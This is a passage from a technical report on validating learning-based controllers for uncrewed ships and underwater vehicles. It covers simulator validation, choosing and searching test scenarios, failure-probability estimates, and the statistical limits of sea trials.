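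Randomization during training seems to have helped Cui and colleagues, who tested their controllers at sea on a 17-ton uncrewed vessel with an operator on board. A controller trained without it steered with rapid oscillations, while one trained with varied currents, sensor noise and commands followed a smoother path. The coastline and fixed obstacles in the test came from the simulator's map, but the other ships that the vessel detected by their radio signals were real.

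Randomization changes the numbers in a model but usually not its equations. If the simulator has no term for a rate limiter or for how sideways drag changes during a turn, varying the hull's mass will not add one. In *FinsSim*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this with three models of the same underwater robot. They recorded the robot's movements in a pool and replayed the same commands in each model. The model calibrated on the robot had a normalised error of 0.315, while the other two had errors of 1.104 and 1.374.

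They then trained controllers on each model and tested whether the real robot could hold eight positions to within 10 cm and 10° for ten seconds. The controller from the calibrated model succeeded at seven. Controllers from the other models succeeded at none, with or without randomization. On one of the poorer models, randomization reduced the average position error from 0.75 m to 0.20 m, but this was not enough to pass. Even with only eight positions, the difference between seven successes and none is far too large to be due to chance, but the result comes from a single robot in a pool.

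The payload experiment by Roche and colleagues shows that a controller can do well in a randomized simulator and still fail on the real vehicle. During training, they varied the simulated vehicle's volume and balance enough to cover the added weight. The rewards in simulation suggested that two of the three controllers would cope, one trained on CFD results and the other on drag measurements from the real vehicle, but only the one trained on CFD results did so in the tank. The model based on drag measurements treated each direction of motion separately, and they suspect that this contributed to the failure.

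Randomization can evidently make a controller more robust, but it does not validate the simulator. Even if the survey vessel's network performs well on a thousand simulated hulls, the developers still have to show that the real hull falls within the range those hulls cover and that the model includes the effects that matter.

### Steps for validating a simulator

The MASS Code sets no standard for simulators, so the developers and the assessor need to agree on a validation procedure themselves. The published experiments suggest a procedure with six steps.

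1. Write down what the simulator has to predict, for which controller and in which conditions, and the largest acceptable gap. For the survey vessel, the closest distance to another boat matters more than the average distance from the survey line.
2. Measure the parts separately. Engineers can hold the vessel still and record its thrust at fixed commands, time the delay between command and thrust, let the vessel coast to measure drag, and record sensor noise and delays. Batista and colleagues found it hard to separate thruster effects from hull effects using field data alone.
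3. Replay recorded manoeuvres in the simulator and compare the motion, as Zhang and colleagues did. These should be manoeuvres that the engineers did not use to fit the model.
4. Run the finished controller on matched tasks in both settings, including tasks with faults and different payloads. This step is necessary even after a good replay, because a controller reacts to small errors and may amplify them.
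5. Find the cause of any large gap, correct the simulator, and repeat the comparison with new runs. Engineers who tune a simulator until it reproduces one set of runs cannot use the same runs to show that it is accurate.
6. Record the range of speeds, waves, loads and faults in the comparison, the versions of the simulator and controller, and any gaps that remain.

The fifth step may require equipment that few developers own. *Marinarium* (2026) describes a test facility where researchers use an underwater motion-capture system to learn the difference between simulated and real motion, then add it to the simulator as a correction. The method needs very accurate measurements of the real vehicle, and the range of movements in the data limits how good the correction can be.

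### Conditions outside the comparison

A simulator can match a vessel at one speed and be badly wrong at another. In the BlueBoat measurements, forward drag rose with the square of speed, which gives about 8 newtons at 1 metre per second and 31 at 2 metres per second. A simpler model that made drag proportional to speed could match the drag at 1 metre per second but would then predict only about half the drag at 2. Roche and colleagues had a similar problem with their measured drag model, which came mostly from slow runs. It was closer to CFD results than the box shortcut at low speeds, but further from them above about 0.43 metres per second.

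The gaps between simulation and field results in separate tests may not predict the gap when the test conditions are combined. In the Kingfisher experiment, the boat used more effort in the field than in simulation when its payload was 20 cm off centre, and also with the largest target errors. When Batista and colleagues combined these with a 30% loss of command to one thruster, the boat used less effort in the field than in simulation. With 15 runs, this reversal may be partly chance, but adding up the separate gaps would not have predicted it.

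The comparison may also leave out part of the system. With the real camera and floating bottles, the Kingfisher collected 35 of 40 bottles without help. Wind had carried the other five outside the search area. The component that chose the next target had no memory of bottles that left the camera's view. This weakness could not have shown up in the 210 runs with programmed targets.

Some extrapolation is reasonable, since buoyancy obeys the same law in small waves and large ones. But rough water adds effects that hardly matter in calm water, such as propellers drawing in air, spray on the camera, and the hull slamming into the next wave. A retrained controller may also move the vessel in ways the comparison never included, even in wave conditions that it covered. If the survey vessel's developers have matched runs only in waves up to 0.5 m, their simulated hours in 1.5 m waves rely on physics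 they haven't checked against the real vessel. They should obtain matched runs in rougher water or lower the wave limit in the claim until they have them.

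## Choosing which situations to simulate

Once the developers have a simulator that matches the survey vessel, they have to decide which situations to run in it. Suppose they divide the vessel's working conditions into six sea states, four currents, five traffic patterns, eight fault conditions (no fault, or one of seven single faults) and six types of mission. This makes 6 × 4 × 5 × 8 × 6 = 5,760 combinations. Running each once for 15 minutes takes 1,440 simulated hours. With 10,000 simulated copies running in parallel, they could finish in 15 minutes. At sea, the same programme would fill more than seven 200-hour trials, and the crew would have to wait for each sea state and break equipment on purpose.

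The developers could then truthfully report covering 100% of the grid, but this would reveal little about how often the vessel will fail.

### Gaps in the grid

Waves, currents and the positions of other ships vary continuously, but the grid contains only a few values of each. If it includes waves with periods of 4 and 6 seconds but not 5, and the hull's natural roll period is 5 seconds, it omits the waves that make the vessel roll most. Doubling the numbers of sea states, currents and traffic patterns would raise the total to 46,080 runs and still leave gaps between the values.

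*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) discusses this problem for self-driving cars. It distinguishes a *logical scenario*, which gives a range for each parameter, from a *concrete scenario*, which fixes every value. Each of the 5,760 combinations is a logical scenario, and one run tests a single concrete scenario within it. The boundaries between logical scenarios are largely arbitrary, which is one reason Zhao and colleagues distrust coverage figures.

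Faults also occur in sequence. A vessel that loses a thruster and then its compass may behave differently from one that loses them in the opposite order, because the controller has already changed its steering when the second fault occurs. Seven faults make 42 ordered pairs, which would bring the grid to 36,000 combinations and 9,000 hours. Even this grid leaves out timing, although a thruster failure ten seconds before another ship turns poses a different problem from one ten minutes before.

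A vessel with bounded adaptation needs even more runs. If it can adjust three steering parameters, and the developers test five settings of each, the original grid grows to 720,000 runs. The settings also depend on what the vessel has recently experienced. If every 15-minute run starts from the factory settings, the developers never test a vessel that has just put down a heavy payload after adapting to it all morning.

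In *The Challenges of Building Trust in Autonomous Navigation Systems*, Vasanthan, van de Merwe and colleagues (2025) describe deciding which simulations to run, and how many, as a major obstacle. Testers can't simulate every situation, so they need a way to choose.

### Benchmark sets

The simplest way to choose situations is to use an existing list. In 1987 H. Imazu proposed 22 traffic situations for testing automated collision avoidance, and developers still use them. *Generating Structured Set of Encounters for Verifying Automated Collision and Grounding Avoidance*, by Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues, points out two weaknesses in the list. The ships' speeds, courses and positions are fixed, even though a small change in any of them can completely alter what an automated system does. In situations with several other ships, the ships all converge on the same point at the same moment,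 which rarely happens at sea.

Pedersen and colleagues at DNV proposed 55 situations, each with one to three other ships. They chose these using historical traffic, interviews with experienced navigators, and an analysis of how the collision regulations interact. They intend the set for rapid "pre-screening". A system that fails any of the situations needs a software update and another round of screening. Once it passes all 55, it is ready for harder tests.

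For those harder tests, DNV offers a free program that generates encounters by working backwards. The tester chooses the vessel's speed and course and the type of encounter, such as a ship crossing from starboard. The program calculates where the vessel will be 10 to 20 minutes later, places the other ship near that point, and works out where that ship must have started. It discards the result if the other ship's path crosses land or the encounter is not the type the tester chose.

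The Maritime Research Institute Netherlands (MARIN) has used the 55 situations to test VOYAGER AI, a commercial navigation system from Robosys. According to MarineLink's *Robosys Validates VOYAGER AI Maritime Autonomy Software* (2026), the tests also included dense recorded traffic, fishing vessels, random encounters and cases written by experts. The article contains no scores and describes MARIN's testbed as one that will be able to validate such systems "once mature", so it is stronger evidence that the software was tested than that it performed well.

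The set would only partly suit the invented survey vessel. In the 20 situations that Pedersen and colleagues print in full, the other ships travel at between 0.5 and 1.9 times the speed of the ship under test. A survey vessel mapping the seabed at 4 knots beside a lane of 12-knot ships would often meet vessels travelling at three times its speed. The situations vary the traffic but not the waves or the state of the thrusters.

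A public benchmark has a further weakness when the system learns, because developers can train a network on the same 55 situations. The network may then handle those situations perfectly without handling others any better. An assessor should ask what the training data contained and withhold some test encounters from the developers.

### Recorded traffic and random sampling

Testers can also take encounters from real ship tracks. Most large ships broadcast their position, course and speed by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). For its testbed, MARIN combined the judgement of experienced seafarers with AIS data from two sea areas (*Autonomy testbed for USVs*, 2026). AIS recordings are useful mainly because they show how often each kind of encounter happens, which the survey vessel's owner needs to know for the operational profile.

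However, many small boats carry no AIS transmitter, so the recordings leave out some of the traffic that a coastal survey vessel will meet. A ship replayed from a recording also keeps its recorded course whatever the simulated vessel does, whereas a real officer might react. Most recorded encounters are also undramatic, because the crews acted early.

*Development of collision-case-based testing scenarios for validating autonomous ship collision-avoidance algorithms* (Lee, Namgung and Kim, 2025) bases its scenarios on real collisions instead. These provide the dangerous situations that ordinary traffic lacks, but they reflect the mistakes of human crews. Pedersen and colleagues warn that an automated system may be unable to handle situations that navigators find easy, and collision reports will not describe those situations.

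Random sampling draws the conditions for each run by chance. If they are drawn in proportion to the operational profile, the share of runs that fail directly estimates how often the vessel will fail in service, provided the simulator is accurate. No other method gives this estimate as simply. However, nearly all the runs are uneventful, and a failure that occurs in one encounter out of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of not appearing in 1,000 random runs.

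### Searching for failures

Search methods use the results of earlier runs to decide what to try next. In *adaptive stress testing*, a second learning program controls the disturbances, such as the wind, the sensor noise or the other ships, and learns to make the system under test fail. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, look for the most likely path to a failure rather than for any failure at all. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the disturbances at each step, the program tries to

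maximise Pr(x₁) × Pr(x₂) × … × Pr(xₙ), on condition that the run ends in a failure.

The condition alone would be too easy to meet, since three ships that deliberately ram a survey boat will sink it however well it steers. The probabilities direct the search towards failures that might really happen. Researchers have since tried the method on simulated ferries in *Identification of Failure Modes in the Collision Avoidance System* (2022) and Vatle, Eriksen and Mengshoel's *Green Urban Mobility with Autonomous Electric Ferries*.

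*Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic* (2022) instead uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next one. Testers write each requirement in a formal language, Signal Temporal Logic, so that a program can score every run. If the requirement is that the survey vessel always stays at least 20 m from other vessels, the score can be the smallest distance in the run minus 20 m. A closest pass of 26 m scores +6, and one of 12 m scores −8, which is a violation. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction, then estimates the scores of situations not yet simulated. The program next simulates a situation where the predicted score is low or the uncertainty is high. Testing stops when a run violates the requirement, or when the model's predictions are certain enough across the whole range of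 conditions.

This gives testers a rule for stopping, and in a case study on a small high-speed vessel it identified failures that would have been hard to find by hand. But the confidence depends on the model's assumption that similar situations produce similar scores. A learned controller may steer the vessel ahead of another ship at one bearing and astern of it when the bearing changes by a single degree. Near such a switch, the model can predict a wrong score with high confidence.

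### A search for collisions, step by step

*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) applies adaptive stress testing to a simulated ship built from separate models of the hull, engine, rudder, autopilot and collision avoidance. The models exchange inputs and outputs, but the search program has no access to their internal workings. Assessors often lack this access too, because suppliers may keep their software secret.

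The collision-avoidance system was simple and hand-written, with a known weakness. When another ship came too close, it cut the throttle to half and turned to starboard by a fixed angle, but it could respond to only one ship at a time. The search program controlled two other ships.

1. It picks one of 100 starting positions, which the team had made with DNV's encounter generator, and lets all three ships sail undisturbed for 250 seconds.
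2. It observes the ships' positions and speeds and the commands to the throttle and rudder, then sets a new waypoint for each of the two ships. A waypoint may turn a ship by up to 30° and always takes it onward towards its destination.
3. When one of the two ships comes within 300 m of its waypoint, the program sets the next, up to five for each ship.
4. The run ends when the ship under test collides, strays from its route for too long, or arrives. It also ends if the other two ships hit each other.
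5. If the run ends without a failure, the program receives a penalty that grows with the distance by which the ships missed. During the run it earns rewards for heading towards an interception and loses them for abrupt changes of direction.
6. After each batch of runs, the program adjusts its policy to earn more, and repeats the process for 10 million decisions.

After training, the program caused a collision from 68 of the 100 starting positions. Sitorus and colleagues repeated the training four more times, and the five totals ranged from 64 to 69. Each training run took an average of 5.4 days on 64 processor cores.

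They also compared three learning algorithms. The one with a memory of earlier observations averaged 66.8 collisions, a similar one without memory averaged 65.2, and a third averaged 51.8. They take this as evidence that memory helps when the search program sees only part of the system. But each algorithm had five training runs, and the version without memory scored between 58 and 71, so the gap of 1.6 between the versions with and without memory could easily be due to chance.

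The other two ships were steered to hit the ship under test, so the 68 collisions do not mean that it would collide in 68% of encounters at sea. The team did not measure how likely such manoeuvres are in real traffic. In place of that probability, they used a penalty for abrupt turns, based on a bell-shaped curve they chose themselves. A human tester therefore has to judge which of the collisions could plausibly happen. Vasanthan and colleagues think people will still have to do this even when software generates and scores the runs, partly because terms in the collision regulations such as "ample time" are hard to turn into a formula.

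Runs without a collision need to be interpreted just as carefully. From two of the starting positions that the team examined closely, no algorithm caused a collision, because the other ships were too slow or too badly placed to reach the ship under test. From another position, two algorithms caused no collision, but the third did by sending a ship in at a much wider angle. A tester using only those two would have seen no collision and might have called the situation safe.

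Sitorus and colleagues then made one change to the collision-avoidance system, so that it turned to port instead of starboard. The trained search program now caused only 19 collisions, but after further training on both versions it caused 55 with each. Much of the apparent improvement in safety had arisen because the search program had been trained against the earlier version. For the survey vessel, whose network the operator retrains every winter, a search tuned to last year's release may likewise find few failures in the new one simply because the search is out of date.

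### When searching is no better than chance

*Search-Based Generation of Waypoints for Triggering Self-Adaptations in Maritime Autonomous Vessels* (Nylænder, Arrieta and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that looks for routes on which a self-adapting vessel ought to start adapting. The program makes small changes to a planned route to find versions that the existing navigation software follows badly. It has two competing aims, to keep the new waypoints close to the old ones and to make the vessel's actual path as long as possible compared with the straight lines of the original route. The study tested only the search, because the adaptive software was still under development.

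The team compared three variants of the search with purely random changes on three simulated vessels, using 30 repetitions of 10,000 simulations each. On the surface ship, all three variants did better than random. On one underwater vehicle, two did better and one did worse. On the other, there was no significant difference.

When a developer reports using a sophisticated search to find test situations, an assessor should ask for a comparison with random selection. For the survey vessel with bounded adaptation, the developers would also need to include routes on which the vessel should keep its settings unchanged, because unnecessary adaptation can cause problems.

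### Coverage and residual risk

Suppose a search has found forty failures and the developers have fixed them all. The owner still needs to know how often the vessel will fail. Coverage figures are not enough to work this out because, as Zhao and colleagues explain, these figures show which conditions the testers tried, not how likely the vessel is to fail in the conditions it will meet.

Zhao and colleagues propose to measure the *probability of failure per scenario* (pfs), the chance that the system fails in a scenario drawn at random from its operational profile. If testers divide the scenarios into n types,

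pfs = (w₁ × p₁) + (w₂ × p₂) + … + (wₙ × pₙ)

where w is the share of real operation that belongs to each type and p is the probability of failure within it. Without the division into types, the sum becomes an integral over all possible scenarios.

The invented figures below apply this to the survey vessel's encounters with other ships.

| Type of encounter | Share of encounters | Probability of failure | Contribution to pfs |
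|---|---|---|---|
| One ship, open water | 90% | 0.0001 | 0.00009 |
| Crossing traffic near the shipping lane | 9% | 0.001 | 0.00009 |
| Two ships at once, with a weak thruster | 1% | 0.02 | 0.00020 |
| All encounters | 100% | | 0.00038 |

If the vessel has one encounter every two hours and fails dangerously only during encounters, its failure rate is 1.9 per 10,000 hours, nearly twice the owner's limit. Removing every failure of the third type would reduce the rate to 0.9 per 10,000 hours, which is within the limit.

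A tester who gave the three types equal weight, as a plain grid does, would calculate a pfs of 0.007, about 18 times too high. The original figure would itself be too low if the vessel moved to a busy strait where the shares are 50%, 45% and 5%, because its pfs there would be 0.0015, four times as high.

The number of faults that testers find is an equally poor guide. Suppose the steering network has eleven faults. One causes 50 failures in every 100,000 encounters and the other ten cause one each, so the pfs is 60 in 100,000. If testers search for unusual situations and find all ten rare faults, and the developers fix them, 50 failures remain, a reduction of 17%. If testers find only the common fault and the developers fix it, 10 failures remain, a reduction of 83%.

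This pattern is plausible. Zhao and colleagues cite E. Adams's study of large IBM software systems, in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure, on average, only once in 5,000 years of operation.

Testers can sometimes correct for concentrating on dangerous situations. If they make a thruster fault 100 times as common in simulation as it is at sea, and draw everything else from the profile, each failure with that fault counts as one hundredth of a failure in the estimate. This technique, *importance sampling*, works when the testers know how probable a situation is both in simulation and at sea. Those probabilities are much harder to work out when a search program learns to steer ships into a collision, so its results are usually better for finding faults than for estimating risk.

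### Chosen scenarios against ordinary operation

Zhao and colleagues agree that chosen scenarios tend to suit finding faults and that ordinary operation tends to suit measuring reliability. But they show that chosen scenarios are not always better at finding faults than *mile-based testing*, in which a vehicle covers real or simulated distance and meets situations as they come.

In their simplest model, a system has one fault, which causes failure in a fraction q of ordinary scenarios. If any test reveals the fault, the developers remove it completely. After t ordinary tests, the expected pfs is

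q × (1 − q)ᵗ

because (1 − q)ᵗ is the probability that every test misses the fault. With chosen scenarios, the chance of revealing the fault in a single test is d instead of q. If d is the same for every type of scenario, choosing helps only when d is larger than q, which means that the testers have to be right about where the danger lies.

The outcome is less obvious when the fault affects only one type of encounter. Suppose the survey vessel's developers have 1,000 runs to divide among ten types of encounter, and a fault causes failure in 2% of encounters of one type. If they divide the runs equally, that type gets 100, and the chance of finding the fault is 87%.

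If this type of encounter makes up only 1% of real encounters, random sampling gives it about ten runs and has an 18% chance of finding the fault, so equal division is much better. If it makes up 40%, random sampling gives it about 400 runs and is almost certain to find the fault, while equal division still misses it 13% of the time. Missing the fault is also far more serious then, because it would cause failure in 0.8% of all encounters instead of 0.02%. Equal division therefore helps most with rare situations and can be a poor choice for those the vessel meets every day.

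The model assumes that a repair removes the fault and adds no new one. This is optimistic for a neural network, since retraining it to handle one encounter can change how it steers in others.

### Dividing the runs for the survey vessel

The survey vessel's developers have good reason to use several of these methods and to separate finding faults from measuring risk. They can start with the 55 benchmark situations, adjusted for a slow boat, because a network that fails those is not worth testing further. They can then search for failures, add cases from recorded traffic and the hazard analysis, and fix the faults they find. None of these runs should count towards the estimate of risk, because the developers chose the situations for their difficulty and then changed the network in response to the results.

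To estimate the pfs, the developers need a fresh random sample of encounters from the operational profile, run on the finished release. At one encounter every two hours, a target of one failure per 10,000 hours requires a pfs of at most 0.0002. To support that figure with 95% confidence, the network has to complete about 15,000 random encounters without a failure. That is 3,750 simulated hours, and more than two and a half times as many runs as the 5,760 in the grid. If one run fails and the developers retrain the network to correct the failure, they need a new sample.

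## What a sea trial reveals and how much its hours prove

The survey vessel will meet other ships about 100 times during its 200-hour sea trial, at a rate of one encounter every two hours. Its developers can run 15,000 random encounters in simulation, so the trial adds very little to the total. The trial is worth the expense mainly because the water, the sensors and the other crews are real and can expose faults that the developers did not know to include in the simulator.

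### Faults that appear only at sea

In January 2023 the UK's National Oceanography Centre (NOC) took Autosub 5, an AUV about 6 m long, to sea on the research ship James Cook. *How to Make Underwater Exploration with Autonomous Vehicles More Reliable* (Martin, 2024) reports that on the first attempt the vehicle failed to dive, kept trying, and could not receive Wi-Fi signals. On the second it pitched up by about 60°. The expedition collected no data, and the incident put an end to other expeditions planned in the same area. Autosub 5 chooses its manoeuvres using a tree of rules rather than a trained network, so such problems can affect any marine vehicle, whether or not it learns.

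NOC's engineers reproduced the failure to dive in a simulator, corrected the software, rebuilt the vehicle and tested it at sea in mid-2023. The old software faults did not return and the navigation sensors worked, but the camera sensors had problems and the team had to replace some actuators. Martin, who had led the simulator's development for four and a half years, concludes that the simulator helps most with software and least with electronics and mechanical parts. On a later deployment, the vehicle's batteries caught fire at a depth of 4,000 m.

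The survey vessel's trial could reveal similar problems. Developers often simulate sensor noise as a separate random error on each reading, but at sea one steep wave can roll the hull, throw spray over the camera and fill the radar picture with false echoes all at once. Parts that work on their own may fail when they are combined, for instance if the seabed sonar draws enough current at startup to reset the compass. During launch and recovery, the hull swings from a crane with its propellers out of the water, and if the steering network is already running, it receives readings unlike any in its training. Other people are also hard to predict. A skipper who has never seen an uncrewed boat may come closer to look, and ship tracks recorded in earlier years would not include this.

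Testers do not need many hours to find common faults. If the compass resets at every launch, the crew will know on the first morning. Even a fault that appears in one launch out of 20 on average has a 64% chance of showing up at least once in 20 launches.

### How a 22-day trial yields 13 days of testing

The Autosub 5 trial in 2023 lasted 22 days. Loading and unloading took two days, travel three and bad seas four, which left 13 days, or about 60%, for testing in the water. Martin estimates that without the earlier simulation work, the team would have spent another 2.5 days fixing problems, leaving only 10.5 for tests.

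If the survey vessel's owner loses time in the same proportion, 20 days of testing will take about 34 days. A small coastal boat spends less time travelling to its test area than an ocean-going ship, but smaller waves keep it in harbour.

Bad weather can bias a trial as well as delay it. The owner's claim covers waves up to 1.5 m, but a cautious crew may stay ashore when the forecast approaches that limit, and the 200 hours will then come mostly from calmer water. An owner who wants hours in rough water has to pay the crew and the support boat to wait for rough weather.

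Testers can provoke the most dangerous faults only in a mild form, or not at all. They can halve the command to a thruster, as Batista and colleagues did with the Kingfisher, or unplug a satellite receiver, but they will not set a battery on fire. They can ask a fishing boat to cross ahead of the survey vessel, but its skipper will leave plenty of room and turn away early if something looks wrong, so the trial doesn't test how the vessel responds when a skipper makes a mistake at the last moment.

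### The zero-failure calculation

Suppose the vessel completes all 200 hours without a dangerous failure. If it fails at a constant rate of λ failures per hour, the probability of no failure in T hours is

P(no failure) = e^(−λT)

The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean trial becomes. At some rate the probability drops to 5%, and an assessor who wants 95% confidence rules out all rates above that one. Setting e^(−λT) equal to 0.05 and solving for λ gives

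λ ≤ −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3 / T

For 200 hours, the limit is 0.015 failures per hour, or about one failure per 67 hours. The owner's target is one per 10,000 hours, which is about 150 times stricter. The vessel would need to run for roughly 30,000 hours without a failure to support that target. That would take 3.4 years running day and night, more than eight years at 10 hours a day, and nearly 14 if the owner also lost the same proportion of days as NOC did.

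The same formula gives the chance that vessels of different quality would pass the 200-hour trial.

| True failure rate | Chance of a clean 200-hour trial |
|---|---|
| One per 10,000 hours (the target) | 98% |
| One per 1,000 hours | 82% |
| One per 200 hours | 37% |
| One per 67 hours | 5% |
| One per 20 hours | Less than 0.01% |

The trial is good at screening out very bad vessels, since one that fails every 20 hours has almost no chance of passing. But it can hardly distinguish a vessel that meets the target from one that fails ten times as often, because both will probably pass.

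The 95% confidence level means that a vessel with a failure rate above the limit would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean trial. It does not mean that this vessel has a 95% probability of being below the limit. Estimating that probability requires information from outside the trial. An assessor can also choose a lower confidence level. At 50%, the 200 hours support a rate of one failure per 289 hours, and demonstrating the target takes about 6,900 hours. This requirement is easier to meet, but a vessel that only just misses the target has almost an even chance of passing.

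Requiring 30,000 hours without a failure would also be a harsh test of a good vessel. A vessel that exactly meets the target has only a 5% chance of passing, and even one ten times better has a 26% chance of failing at least once. After one failure, the owner needs a total of about 47,000 hours to support the same claim. Ten identical vessels running at once could complete 30,000 hours in 125 days, but on the same coast in the same summer they would all meet much the same weather.

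### The infeasibility argument

Aviation engineers faced this problem much earlier and in a more extreme form. Airliners had to have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours, and researchers explained in two 1993 papers why no one could demonstrate such a low rate by testing.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. It would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or about 1.1 million years, before failing. Even if testers ran 10,000 copies at once, they would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

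Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also considered whether the trend of improvement as developers repair faults could replace long testing. In one program the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. By extending this trend, they calculated that testers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required level, and that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Running tests faster than real time would help with slow systems, but a flight controller processes ten or more inputs a second, which leaves little room for acceleration. Tests of a steering controller at sea can't be accelerated at all, because testers can't speed up the waves.

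Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion and expressed it in a form that is easy to remember. An observer who starts with no idea of the failure rate and sees a system run for T hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another T hours. More generally, the chance of a further t hours without failure is

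T / (T + t)

If the survey vessel works 2,000 hours a year, an observer who knows only that it completed 200 clean hours should give it a 9% chance of a clean first year. The formula assumes a particular mathematical description of the observer's ignorance, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that changing that description would not close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

They also found that repairs had diminishing returns. After 40 failures in a command and control system, the total test time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Testers had already found the faults that caused frequent failures, so each later fault took longer to find and repairing it improved reliability less.

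The argument became more widely known through its application to cars. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, used the US rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles as its benchmark. Autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Estimating a survey vessel's rate of dangerous failures with similar precision would require about 96 such failures, which would take 960,000 hours if the vessel exactly met its target.

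For more frequent events, such as injuries and crashes, Kalra and Paddock calculated that a few million miles without failure could demonstrate an acceptable rate. The survey vessel's target of one failure per 10,000 hours is also far less strict than an airliner's. It falls within what Butler and Finelli called "moderate reliability", which covers rates from one failure per thousand hours to one per ten million. A large fleet could accumulate 30,000 hours in service fairly quickly, but the owner needs the evidence before release, when there is one vessel and a budget for 20 days.

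Engineers still disagree about what follows from this. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, describe some respected practitioners who think probabilities should not apply to design faults, and others who cite the infeasibility argument as a reason to certify software by good development practice alone. Littlewood and Strigini accept neither view. They argue that if the evidence justifies only modest confidence, the assessor should say so, and society can then decide whether to accept the risk. They also reject the fixed limits that other writers had attributed to them, because the strongest claim that testing can support varies with the system and the budget. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably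 not in every case, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

Computers have become faster since 1993 and, as Littlewood and Strigini observed in their later article, developers can now simulate very long tests, so the number of hours is less often the limit. The doubts are now about whether the test equipment reproduces real demands and whether it detects failures.

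### Where a sea trial departs from the assumptions

Even the figure of one failure per 67 hours is optimistic unless four conditions hold. The vessel's system has to stay the same during the trial and afterwards. The trial has to match the operational profile. The hours have to be independent, so that a morning without failures does not make an afternoon without failures more likely. Finally, somebody has to notice every failure.

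Engineers rarely go 20 days without changing a vessel. NOC's team swapped actuators during its trial, and most teams will fix a software fault they find on board. If the survey vessel's developers change the steering network before the twelfth day, only the last nine days, or 90 hours, test the version they intend to release. Those hours support a claim of at most one failure per 30 hours. Strictly, a new compass or propeller also makes a different system, although an assessor can often accept a like-for-like replacement. Bounded adaptation also divides the hours. If the vessel spends 150 hours at its usual steering settings and 50 at all the others, the 50 hours support a claim of at most one failure per 17 hours at those other settings. An operator who retrains the network after the trial has no direct hours for the new version, and needs a separate argument to justify using any of the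 old evidence.

The profile is just as hard to match. In the owner's claim, about a third of the working hours fall near the shipping lane, but a safety officer may want to keep an untried vessel away from it. If the trial includes only 20 hours there, it supports only a claim of at most one failure per 7 hours for the part of the job with the most traffic. The support boat can also distort the results, because crews who see it may keep clear of both boats when they would have passed close to the survey vessel alone.

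Hours at sea are also correlated. Weather comes in spells, the same ferry passes at the same times each day, and a fouled sensor stays fouled until someone cleans it. Twenty consecutive days in June may contain only three or four weather patterns. The owner would learn more from the same 200 hours if the crew spread them over several months, although each extra outing adds travel and loading.

Finally, observers are likely to notice a collision but can miss an unplanned pass within 20 m of a small boat, because the boat may carry no transmitter and they may be looking the other way. If the crew and the instruments notice only half of the dangerous failures, a trial with none on record supports a claim of at most one failure per 33 hours, instead of one per 67. Failures of underwater vehicles are even harder to notice because the vehicles work out of sight. Testers can check how reliably they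 record close passes by having the support boat pass within 20 m of the vessel ten times, when the observers do not expect it, and counting how many of the passes end up in the log.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

The zero-failure calculation ignores anything known about the vessel before the trial. The survey vessel's developers have already run thousands of simulated encounters, tested the thrusters separately, and perhaps added a simple device that stops the vessel when another boat comes too close. Bayesian inference can use this knowledge. It starts from a *prior*, a distribution of belief over the possible failure rates, and updates it with the trial results to produce a *posterior*.

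The prior is the weak point, because a complete one assigns a probability to every possible failure rate and nobody has evidence for so much detail. If assessors fill the gaps with a convenient curve, they add assumptions they cannot justify, and after a trial with no failures those assumptions may largely determine the conclusion. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced the idea behind conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), which avoids this problem. In CBI, an assessor states only the part of the prior that the evidence supports, then takes the least favourable conclusion that any complete prior consistent with that part would give.

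Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply this to autonomous cars. The assessor makes a single statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is no higher than ε", where ε is the engineering goal, usually much stricter than the rate p that the system has to meet. Zhao and colleagues proved which prior is the least favourable. When there are no failures, it places the whole 90% exactly at ε, the worst rate that still meets the goal, and the other 10% just above p, where an unacceptable system is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. With θ for the prior confidence and hours in place of miles, the posterior confidence that the system meets p after T clean hours is

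θ × e^(−εT) / [θ × e^(−εT) + (1 − θ) × e^(−pT)]

Suppose that before the trial, the survey vessel's assessor is 90% confident that the failure rate is at most one per 100,000 hours, a tenth of the target rate. After 200 hours without a failure, the numerator is 0.9 × e^(−0.002), or 0.898, and the second term of the denominator is 0.1 × e^(−0.02), or 0.098. The posterior confidence that the vessel meets its target is therefore 0.898 / 0.996, or 90.2%, about 0.2 percentage points higher than before the trial.

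Over longer trials, the method saves a good deal of testing, provided prior confidence is high. The table gives the failure-free hours needed for 95% confidence that the system meets the owner's target, assuming the same engineering goal.

| Confidence in the engineering goal before the trial | Clean hours needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 57,100 |
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 94% | 2,100 |

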